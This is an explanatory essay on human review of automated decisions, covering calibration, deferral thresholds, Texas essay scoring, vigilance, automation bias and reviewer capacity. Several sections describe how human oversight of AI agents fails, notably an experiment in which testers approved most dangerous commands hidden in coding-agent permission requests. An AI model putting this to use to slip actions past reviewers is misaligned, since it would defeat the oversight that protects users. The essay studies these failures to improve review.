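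The best recent models state confidence that is closer to their actual accuracy, at least on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models it tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, and Claude Fable 5 was slightly underconfident. But a model that is well calibrated on portraits may not be on other tasks. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence when answering questions from evidence, but was right about 82% of the time.

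Size and reasoning time also help. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Flash-Lite also did worse than Google's older 2.5 models, so newer models are not always better. Small models' worse scores are a problem for anyone automating millions of decisions, who has the most reason to use a small, cheap model.

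The remaining method has the model answer the same question several times and treats agreement as confidence. It fails when the model misunderstands the question in the same way each time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared it with stated confidence and the true-or-false check on 50 hard science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had the strongest correlation with being right (0.31, against 0.21 and 0.19), while stated confidence gave the best risk-coverage curve. The sample was too small to show which method was better, and none was reliable enough to be used alone to decide which answers to withhold. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons reached opposite conclusions, and finds that which method looks best can depend on how researchers measure performance, even on identical answers. Operators are therefore better off drawing the curve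 for each method on their own cases than relying on a published ranking.

Operators of coding agents may want to know before the work starts whether to involve a person. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, every model's forecasts fell, but by less than its success rate did.

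### Thresholds that come with a guarantee

An operator can use labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate below a set limit, instead of trusting the score. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for language models that judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The operator sets a target, such as agreement with the human majority on at least 85% of the cases the model decides, and collects a few hundred cases that people have already judged.

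The procedure starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999. It counts the disagreements among the cases above the threshold and calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be, given the number of cases. It then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before this upper bound passes 15%. For example, if 300 cases lie above a threshold and the model gets 30 of them wrong, the observed rate is 10% but the upper bound is nearly 13%, so the threshold would meet a 15% limit but not a 12% limit.

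Jung and colleagues allowed a 10% chance that an unlucky set of labelled cases would produce a bad threshold. They tested the method on 1,000 random divisions of a collection of real chatbot conversations. When they treated GPT-4's confidence as its actual chance of being right, it decided 95% of the cases but reached the 85% target in only one of the 1,000 divisions. Choosing the threshold from labelled cases without a safety margin reached the target about half the time. The full procedure reached it in 91% of divisions but left 37% of the cases undecided. The models are now old, but the statistical argument does not depend on which model is used.

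The procedure also saves money by using cheap models first and passing their uncertain cases to stronger ones, so GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the evaluations. A company could do the same before involving a person. Its reviewers would then see only the strongest model's uncertain cases, and they would need to be very good to improve on its decisions.

Conformal methods, a wider family of techniques, also use labelled cases to control errors. Many of them return a set of possible answers that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. For "firefighter/paramedic" the set might include both occupation codes, and the operator could send every case with more than one possible answer to a person. The guarantee usually applies to the average over all cases, so a method can meet it while doing badly on a small group. If 2% of cases are of an unusual type and the sets miss the right answer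 for half of them, those misses add only one percentage point to the overall error rate.

These guarantees assume that future cases come from the same pool as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure by choosing thresholds on replies from one group of chatbots and applying them to replies from another. The thresholds still met the target in more than 90% of trials, with slightly lower coverage. This suggests that thresholds can carry over to new chatbots, but the test did not include new kinds of conversation. A threshold that the Bureau of Labor Statistics chose before the pandemic could not have been guaranteed to hold for Covid reports.

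As in the silent comparison of refund claims, it takes many labelled cases to establish that an error rate is low. After 500 decisions without a mistake, the calculation can show only that the rate is below about 0.5%, which could still mean nearly 5,000 errors a day among a million automatic decisions.

### Errors made with high confidence

If people review only the decisions that fall below a confidence threshold, they never see the mistakes that the machine makes with high confidence. In one part of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more, and 21 of them were wrong. With a threshold of 90%, none of those 21 would have gone to a reviewer. Raising the threshold would not have helped much, because the average confidence in that group was 98.5%.

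Inputs that differ from the training data are a common cause of confident errors. A classifier divides its probability among the labels it was trained on, so it gives even something entirely new one of those labels, sometimes with near certainty. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, use the example of a model that learned to tell cats from dogs on pictures in which all the dogs were black and all the cats were white or brown. The model can separate them by colour alone, so it will confidently label a white dog a cat.

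Language models have the same weakness in a less obvious form. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) had models answer each question several times, took the most common answer and averaged the confidence they stated for it. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 18 points on questions like those in the training data and 31 points on other kinds. Training aimed at calibration cut the gaps to 10 and 18 points, which left the models as badly calibrated on unfamiliar questions as they had been on familiar ones before the training.

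Outdated knowledge can have a similar effect. Five of the 100 conjectures that ChatGPT listed as open for Khaitan and colleagues already had published solutions. The model also tended to treat a plausible first step as nearly a proof. The problem it rated highest, at 90%, depended on a set of inequalities it could not prove.

Researchers call confident mistakes "unknown unknowns". Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015), in *Beat the Machine*, paid people to find examples that a classifier would get wrong, with higher pay for more confident mistakes. The participants found more confident errors than the usual testing methods did, and the errors formed coherent groups that the model had missed completely. Lakkaraju and colleagues used that pattern to direct the search. Their method groups similar cases, has a person check a few from each group, and then spends more of the labelling budget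 on groups where mistakes have turned up. Random audits can also find confident errors, but slowly if the errors are rare.

### Cases on which informed people disagree

More training examples helped the bureau's software with Covid reports, but they can't settle a case on which informed people disagree. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair of chatbot replies. An average of 90% of the judges sided with the majority on pairs that the models decided, compared with 82% on pairs that the models declined to decide. The models' uncertainty therefore partly reflected real disagreement between people.

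When only one person reviews an uncertain case, the decision may depend on who that person is. An organization can measure how often reviewers disagree by having two people independently judge a sample of deferred cases. The labels they agree on can help train the machine, but for cases where they disagree, a clearer rule or a panel of reviewers would probably help more than collecting more labels.

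Jung and colleagues tried to make the machine estimate this disagreement. They showed it examples of several people's past choices, had it answer once as each person would, and used the agreement among these answers as the confidence score. On one set of test questions, GPT-4's average calibration gap fell from about 22 points to just under 10. But when they replaced the people's choices with random ones, the gap still fell to 11. Most of the improvement seems to have come from asking several times with different examples rather than from imitating particular people.

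### Texas's automated essay scoring

Texas has tested both conditions on a large scale with its state school exam, STAAR. The exam has had far more written answers since a 2023 redesign, and that December the state began using software to score most of them. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million answers from the reading and writing tests. People scored 28.2% of them, and their scores replaced the software's.

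About 16% of all answers went to people because of low confidence. A separate statistical model predicts whether the scoring engine's mark will match a human one, and the agency sends people the tenth of answers least likely to match. The share reached 16% because the agency retrained the engine on some of that spring's answers, and people scored every answer that either version had flagged. Another 10% went to people at random, and about 2% because the answer was unusual in some way. Texas is an unusually clean test because human scorers do not see the engine's mark and so cannot simply agree with it.

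For short answers, the agency compared the engine with the final human score and also compared pairs of human scorers with each other.

| Short answers | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Engine matches the final human score | 87.1% | 72.5% |
| Two human scorers match each other | 84.8% | 78.9% |

The confidence score clearly works to some extent, because the engine disagreed with people about twice as often on the answers it flagged. If these averages hold throughout, the 16% of short answers with low confidence contained roughly a third of all its disagreements with people. Deferring those answers lowers the disagreement rate from about 13% across all answers to 10% among the rest. Most of the disagreements are still among the answers it did not flag.

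People also seem to do better than the engine on the deferred short answers. Two people agreed with each other 6.4 points more often than the engine agreed with a person, whereas on the random sample the engine agreed with a person slightly more often than a second person did. People's advantage on the deferred answers was 17 points on one tenth-grade question and disappeared on two others. Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy because two people can make the same mistake, but it's hard to see what other standard could be used here.

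The case for deferral is much weaker for essays. On low-confidence essays, two people gave the same mark for a given quality, such as the development of ideas, about 55% of the time on average. The two models that make up the engine matched a human mark 52% and 55% of the time. One person's mark therefore predicts another's hardly better than the engine's mark does. The agency has two people score each deferred essay and adds their marks, which should even out some of the disagreement but doubles the work.

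The agency also checks for strange answers separately from its confidence score, which is a sensible precaution against errors made with high confidence. One check flags answers full of words that do not appear in the engine's training material. Human reviewers gave at least 97% of these answers a zero, so the agency may stop sending them for review.

Two accounts imply that the number of scorers in Texas fell by about two thirds, but they give different figures. In April 2024 an agency official told The Texas Tribune (2024) that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 that year. The agency later told The Austin Chronicle that it had previously hired about 15,000 and had cut that by almost 10,000, for a net saving of about $9.8 million.

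School districts can pay to have a person rescore a test. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that 35% of the 5,420 tests Dallas submitted in 2025 received higher scores, compared with 43% of a smaller batch the year before. Across Texas, scores changed on nearly 6,200 of about 21,600 submitted tests (roughly 29%). Districts took this as evidence that the automated scoring engine marks too harshly.

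The figures alone do not show that. Districts choose which tests to submit, some of those tests were originally scored by people, and rescoring can raise a mark but not lower it. In the agency's random sample from 2024, the engine and the human scorers gave different totals for ideas on about 46% of essays, and neither was consistently higher. If a person rescored essays picked at random and only increases counted, about 23% would gain on that part of the mark alone. The statewide result is therefore close to what ordinary disagreement would produce. In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against districts that had sued over the scoring, and said that rescoring can show that a person and a machine disagreed but not which of them was right.

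Third grade is harder to explain away. Of roughly 450 third-grade tests from Dallas, 85% came back higher, and nearly 40% rose by four points or more on a ten-point scale. About 70% of the third-grade tests submitted across the state also rose. Ordinary disagreement could not do that, so something probably went wrong with the marking of those essays, and low-confidence review did not catch it. (A later rescoring, which raised about 27,000 results, involved no answers that the engine had marked, according to The Texas Tribune.)

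Since December 2025 the state has also automatically rescored essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A law passed in 2025 requires the same under the exam that replaces STAAR in 2027–28, according to the Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The rule selects essays by how a mistake would affect the student, regardless of the engine's confidence, so it can catch high-confidence errors that a confidence threshold would miss.

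### Professionals working with stronger models

The Texas engine imitates human markers, so their marking limits how good it can look. People may have less to add when a machine can outperform them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Combinations did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. This fits the deferral rule that a case should go to a person only if the person is likely to do better on it than the machine.

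Models have improved a lot since those experiments. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a randomized trial at Yale in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions. Some worked alone, and the others each had one of 13 language models. Experienced professionals graded the results out of seven. On analysis and writing tasks, people with a model averaged 4.34, compared with 3.52 for people working alone.

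Merali also had the models do the same tasks without a person. Their grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in training compute, and the best averaged above 6. People using the models scored about 4.3 whether the model was weak or strong. That was better than the weak models' own grade of about 3.5, but worse than the strongest models, which scored between 5 and 6 alone. Better models therefore did not improve the quality of people's work on these tasks, though people finished faster with newer ones.

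The participants did a task with a chatbot's help rather than checking a finished decision, so this was not a trial of human review. Some may never have seen the model's best work, because they asked it for only pieces of the answer. They earned the same $15 bonus for any grade of 5 or more, so they had little reason to aim for a 6. The tasks were also not ones on which the model was uncertain. A model that averages 6 may still do badly on some tasks, and the trial does not show whether people would have improved its answers on those.

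An earlier trial by the same economist, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), gave a different result. In it, 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with models of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in computing power raised the translators' grades by 0.18 standard deviations and made them 12.3% faster. The less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others. People's work can therefore reflect at least some of a model's improvement. The results may differ because a translator can check a draft against the original sentence by sentence, while a consultant has nothing similar to check an excellent report against.

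## Whether reviewers go on noticing errors

A reviewer who could improve on the machine's answer still has to notice that it is wrong. Sceptics expect people to stop noticing, for several reasons that are easy to confuse. Attention fades over a long watch (the vigilance decrement). People also tend to miss things that are rare (the low-prevalence effect), give up their own judgement when a machine contradicts it (automation bias), and approve requests out of habit after approving hundreds like them (approval fatigue). Each problem needs a different remedy. Shorter shifts may help someone who tires after half an hour, but not a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis because the software disagrees.

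### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to do the job well, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev writes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that the aim was to find the best length for a shift.

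Mackworth built a simple imitation of the radar operator's task. A six-inch pointer moved round in regular steps like a clock hand, and occasionally jumped two steps at once. People watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps. In the results, published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of monitoring research written with tank crews in mind.

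Many later experiments found the same decline, with sounds as well as pictures. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half occurring in the first 15. Professionals show signs of it too. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, recorded the brain activity of students doing a dull reaction test and of air traffic controllers supervising 45 minutes of simulated, mostly automated traffic. The signals that marked falling vigilance were much the same in both groups.

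Psychologists still disagree about why people become less attentive when they supervise automation. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, review studies of drivers who supervise partly automated cars and describe two explanations. Paying attention to a task that demands almost nothing may use up a person's mental resources, or the person's mind may wander to something more interesting. One such car needed its driver to act only once every 150 to 250 miles. Drivers in these studies commonly react more slowly to an emergency the longer they have been supervising.

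Detection should decline less when reviewing a queue than when watching a clock hand. A double jump is over in a moment, but a deferred case stays on the screen until the reviewer decides it. In *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent found no decline in detection when signals remained in view. The decline also tends to be steeper when events arrive quickly. Fast laboratory tasks show 30 events a minute, while a reviewer who spends three minutes on each case sees 20 an hour.

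Results for harder tasks are mixed. In experiments by J. A. Adams and colleagues, people watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed some signals throughout. Harry Jerison had people watch three displays and found a decline that began with the first signal. The vigilance decrement is therefore a serious worry for somebody watching live video or the scrolling output of a coding agent, but probably a smaller one for a moderator or an injury coder who works through cases one at a time.

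### Rare errors

Submarines were also rare, and rarity alone causes misses. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, a rough imitation of screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

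One reason is that people who seldom find anything stop looking sooner, as Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) note in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of military personnel who search sonar images for threats on the sea floor. This is sensible if most searches will find nothing, but it means that they miss some targets.

The effect also appears in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a screening service over nine months, so cancers stayed rare in the radiologists' daily reading. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. They knew this session was a test and had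 no clinic to run at the same time, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

People in such experiments often see as well as before but want stronger evidence before they report anything. Signal detection theory, which researchers began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that every case leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong decisions usually arouse more suspicion than right ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer objects when suspicion passes a certain level, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two groups:

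$$d' = z(\text{catch rate})-z(\text{wrong override rate}),$$

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct decisions has a *d′* of 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9.

Suppose this reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting missed errors and wrong overrides equally. The best criterion then depends on how common errors are, because a vague suspicion is more likely to be right in a queue with many errors. The table uses the three queues from the sceptics' argument, in which 36%, 3% and 0.3% of the machine's decisions are wrong.

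| Share of decisions that are wrong | Catch rate | Wrong override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 89% | 5% |
| 3% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 0.3% | 29% | 0.03% |

The reviewer's *d′* is 2.9 in every row, so the catch rate falls by two thirds with no loss of eyesight, skill or effort, only because the reviewer tries to be right as often as possible. If the organization persuaded the same person that a missed error is 100 times as bad as a wrong override, the catch rate in the last queue would rise from 29% to 85%, and wrong overrides would rise to about 3%. Real reviewers do not calculate like this, but the experiments found effects in the same direction.

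An early experiment shows that people's criterion for reporting a target can shift. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 study in which people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger. The researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disc from 2% to 36%. When these targets were more common, people reported more of them but also raised more false alarms. During the session, people also became more reluctant to report anything, especially when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not change.

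An organization may be able to tell why its reviewers are catching fewer errors by also measuring how often they override correct decisions. If the catch rate falls from 80% to 40% only because reviewers have become more reluctant to override, wrong overrides should fall from 2% to less than 0.1%. If reviewers can no longer tell good decisions from bad ones, wrong overrides will stay at the same rate or rise. To measure either rate, the organization needs to know the right answers for some cases.

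Researchers still disagree about how much of Mackworth's decline comes from caution. Reviews in the 1970s attributed most of it to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, but a 1995 analysis of 42 studies found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of the 138 conditions they covered. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that a recent study found a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses (moments when a person is not attending at all). Two later studies using the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the increase in lapses. Changing the rewards might correct a criterion that is too strict, but it would probably do less for a reviewer who is not paying attention.

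### Wrong suggestions from a machine

In the experiments described so far, people searched without a machine's answer, but reviewers usually see the machine's decision before they make their own. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how wrong suggestions affect radiologists. They had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

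| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right about half as often when the suggestion was wrong as when it was correct. Only five of the 27 radiologists were very experienced, so their 46% accuracy on wrong suggestions is a rough figure. Nearly a third of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, so the rarity of errors cannot explain the result. The radiologists had to choose among several grades, and a grade one step away from the right one counted as an error, so the figures do not mean that they missed 54% to 80% of cancers.

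Similar effects appear outside medicine. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, gave 214 university teachers in China the same student paper with a made-up AI detector report, which put the AI share of the text at either 7% or 87%. Teachers who saw the higher figure gave lower marks for language and logical structure, even though the text was identical. Marking some sentences in red strengthened several of these effects. The study used only one paper, of middling quality. Only 16 of the teachers had ever used such a detector, and people with more experience of detectors' mistakes may be harder to sway.

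*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* cites studies in which doctors dismissed correct suggestions from software in favour of their own first impressions. A doctor may well both accept the software's mistakes when they fit an existing hunch and reject its correct answers when they don't. Teaching such a doctor to distrust the software would lead them to catch more of its mistakes but also to override more of its correct answers.

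### A heart-sound system that got steadily worse

The radiologists and the teachers each used a system whose quality stayed the same, but a system in use can also deteriorate, and organizations often count on reviewers to notice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes a randomized trial of whether reviewers notice. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 heartbeat recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. They learned beforehand that the system had been 96% accurate in tests.

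Schlicker and colleagues had written the advice themselves. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the heartbeat on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, which gave the physicians another sign that something was wrong.

The physicians classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block, less than the 90% they would have achieved by accepting all the advice. By the last block their accuracy had dropped to 58%. All the advice in that block was wrong, so they caught only 58% of the errors, even though a system that is always wrong on a yes-or-no question should be fairly easy to detect.

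Half the physicians in the trial gave their own verdict before they saw the advice and could revise that verdict afterwards. Designers often recommend this because a person who has already formed an opinion should be harder to sway. It did not help overall. In the last block, the physicians who judged first ended with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice at the start. The difference between the groups varied from block to block, and each group had only 24 people, so the results are not strong enough to conclude that judging first does harm. But they do not support the claim that it protects against a failing system.

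Because the physicians judged each case before seeing the advice, their unassisted accuracy could be measured. It showed no significant decline over the four blocks, so tiredness is a poor explanation for the fall in the accuracy of their final answers. The rarity of errors is also a poor explanation, since at least half of the advice in the second half was wrong. The physicians were giving up right answers they had already reached. Their confidence in their first verdicts fell although those verdicts were as good as before, and it fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led the physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

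Few of the 48 participants noticed that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, six mentioned it without prompting, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes. A reviewer may therefore correct individual mistakes without reporting that the system as a whole has broken down. A real failure could be slower and harder to spot than this one, in which accuracy fell from 90% to zero over 40 cases, but a hospital doctor would also have the patient's history and other signs to go on. Everyone saw the blocks in the same order, so the trial cannot fully separate the effect of worsening advice from the effect of time.

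### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Approval fatigue comes from repetition. After enough harmless requests from a coding agent, users start approving them before reading them. This habit seems to form around a type of request rather than the whole job, since users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of single actions.

Many users also get rid of the requests. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let practically any command run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. This may be reasonable for a programmer working on a spare machine that holds nothing important, but a measure of how carefully people answer requests leaves out the users who no longer see any.

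The most direct test of whether people notice a dangerous request is an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to the classifier that approves or blocks actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

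The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic's head-to-head figures give the full breakdown.

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier let through, compared with nearly 15% of those it blocked, so the commands it missed were apparently harder for people too.

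The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline accounts for few of the misses. If testers had blocked 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. Even early on, before the session could have tired them much, they approved more than 80% of dangerous commands. Some may have brought a habit of approving from their own work, and others may have read the command attentively but lacked the skill to recognize the danger.

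Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people, and the experiment doesn't track how any one person's attention changes. Testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and more careless from the beginning. Longer sessions also involve both more time on task and more approvals, and a single dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones is a rare target. Any of these could explain the decline. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers blocked harmless commands, so it's also unclear whether testers in longer sessions were less willing to block commands or worse at recognizing dangerous ones.

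Anthropic ran the experiment on its own product and used the result to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be very useful. The testers were also not working on their own code, and programmers whose own files are at risk have more reason to read a command that would delete them. Being watched should, if anything, have made the testers more careful, though they did not know the experiment was about permission requests. Even if programmers did three times as well on their own projects, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

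### Reviewers of AI-written code

Habit should also show up over months of ordinary work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it among people who review code written by AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. They used records from public software projects between January and July 2025, and selected 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of the agents' proposed changes and had written 11,429 reviews in total. A reviewer could approve a change, ask for corrections or just comment.

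Yu and colleagues sorted the reviews by how many the reviewer had already done and divided them into ten equal groups. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first group to 42.4% in the last, and requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%, from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. These figures pool everybody's reviews, so the most prolific reviewers heavily influence them. Approvals rose by less, from 30.1% to 36.8%, between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. About half the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest did not change.

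Reviewers may instead have approved more code because the code got better, in which case they were doing their job well. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues have no direct measure of the code's quality, so they cannot rule this explanation out, but they offer several arguments against it.

A reviewer's own experience predicted approval, but the date hardly did. This is evidence against a general improvement in the agents, which should have raised approval over time whoever was reviewing. The code each reviewer received may still have improved with experience, as reviewers learned which tasks an agent does well and how to describe them. Experience and date are also hard to separate, because they rise together for any one reviewer and the median number of reviews per reviewer was 17.

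Yu and colleagues also found that the reviewers whose approvals rose most were generally those whose comments fell most, and they read this as a sign of less inspection. But the pattern is consistent with better code as well as with habit, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults will approve more and comment less, however carefully they read.

In January 2025, reviewers in the same projects approved the agents' changes in 31% of reviews and human programmers' changes in 38%. By June, approval had risen for the agents' code and fallen for human-written code, leaving the agents' rate about ten percentage points higher. Reviewers had evidently come to treat the agents' work differently rather than becoming more lenient about all code. The comparison doesn't show whether they had good reason to.

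The median time between the submission of a change and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. That includes waiting time, so it isn't evidence that people read more slowly. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is a growing backlog that reviewers cleared with less inspection. This is plausible, but confirming it would require checking whether the changes approved later caused more faults. As it stands, the study shows that approval rises with experience. The testers' experiment is better evidence that people approve things they should have stopped, because the right answer was known in that experiment.

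### Time of day, and studies that found no decline

Reviewers' performance can change within a single morning. Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) studied 197 radiologists who read mammograms at workshops. According to Mou and colleagues, whose deferral method allows for such changes, the radiologists cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, which is 110 more false alarms per thousand healthy women.

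This was a different failure from missing a cancer. The equivalent in a review queue would be a rise in wrong overrides, which an organization would not see if it tracked only its catch rate. Late morning is also too early for fatigue from a long working day. Readings at a workshop, where no patient is waiting, may not follow the same pattern as readings in a clinic, so a hospital would have to measure its own radiologists before changing their hours.

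Other evidence suggests that many people stay accurate throughout a session. In a large collection of crowdsourced picture labels, Mou and colleagues found nine people, out of more than 2,500, who had passed the attention checks but became at least ten points less accurate in the second half of their session. The physicians' unassisted verdicts on heart sounds were as accurate at the end of 40 recordings as at the start. These sessions were short, and the material was fairly varied, unlike Mackworth's monotonous clock task.

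Smith and colleagues tested people who were much more tired. They kept 36 trained military personnel awake for more than 24 hours and had them search sonar images for threats in four sessions. In the last three, software highlighted possible threats, although it missed some and flagged harmless objects. The participants' accuracy held steady across those three sessions. They were still alert during the only session without the software, so the experiment cannot show that the highlighting kept their accuracy up.

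As the hours passed, however, the participants' confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. They also trusted the software less, although it had not changed. Many organizations let reviewers decide which of their own verdicts need a second opinion. Tired reviewers may make that choice less well, even if their verdicts are as good as ever.

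## Whether reviewing capacity can keep up with the number of decisions

Even reviewers who stay accurate all day can check only so many cases. In the example of 100,000 decisions a day, the system deferred 5,000 of them. At two minutes a case, a little faster than the three minutes assumed earlier, these take about 167 hours, or 28 reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases. In general,

$$\text{reviewers}=\frac{\text{decisions a day}\times\text{deferral rate}\times\text{minutes per case}}{\text{reviewing minutes per person a day}}.$$

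Suppose the service grows tenfold, to a million decisions a day, and engineers improve the model enough to cut the deferral rate from 5% to 2.5%. The queue still grows fivefold, to 25,000 cases a day, and needs 139 reviewers. The organization would have to cut the deferral rate to 0.5% to manage with the original 28 reviewers.

The system can limit the review queue to 5,000 cases at any time by lowering the confidence threshold below which it refers decisions to reviewers, but more errors will then go unreviewed. If 3% of decisions are still wrong, a million decisions contain 30,000 errors. Even if all 5,000 cases in the queue were errors and the reviewers caught every one, 25,000 errors would remain. A fixed staff can keep up only if the machine's error rate falls about as fast as its workload grows, in this case from 3% to 0.3% for a tenfold increase in decisions.

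In principle, growth in the number of decisions needn't cause a shortage of reviewers. Chow's rule doesn't depend on volume, so a review that prevents more harm than it costs is still worth paying for when the number of decisions grows tenfold, and a business that makes more decisions usually has more revenue too. The shortage arises when an organization cannot hire and train reviewers quickly enough, or when it pays for the reviews but other people suffer the harm.

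### Delay near full capacity

The staffing formula uses daily averages, but cases arrive in bunches. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, cases arrive at random, review times vary, and the team clears μ cases an hour on average whenever it has work. If λ cases arrive an hour, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}\ \text{hours}.$$

For a team that clears 100 cases an hour, this gives:

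| Arrivals an hour | Average time to a decision | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 minutes | 1 |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 9 |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 19 |
| 99 | 60 minutes | 99 |

If a team can review 100 cases an hour, a 10% increase in arrivals, from 90 an hour to 99, makes the average time from arrival to decision ten times as long. Reviewers who have nothing to do at ten o'clock can't work on the cases that will arrive at eleven, so the team can't recover its idle time. A team with room for ten extra cases an hour clears a burst quickly, but if it has room for only one, the next burst usually comes before it has cleared the last. Above 100 arrivals an hour, the queue grows for as long as the excess continues.

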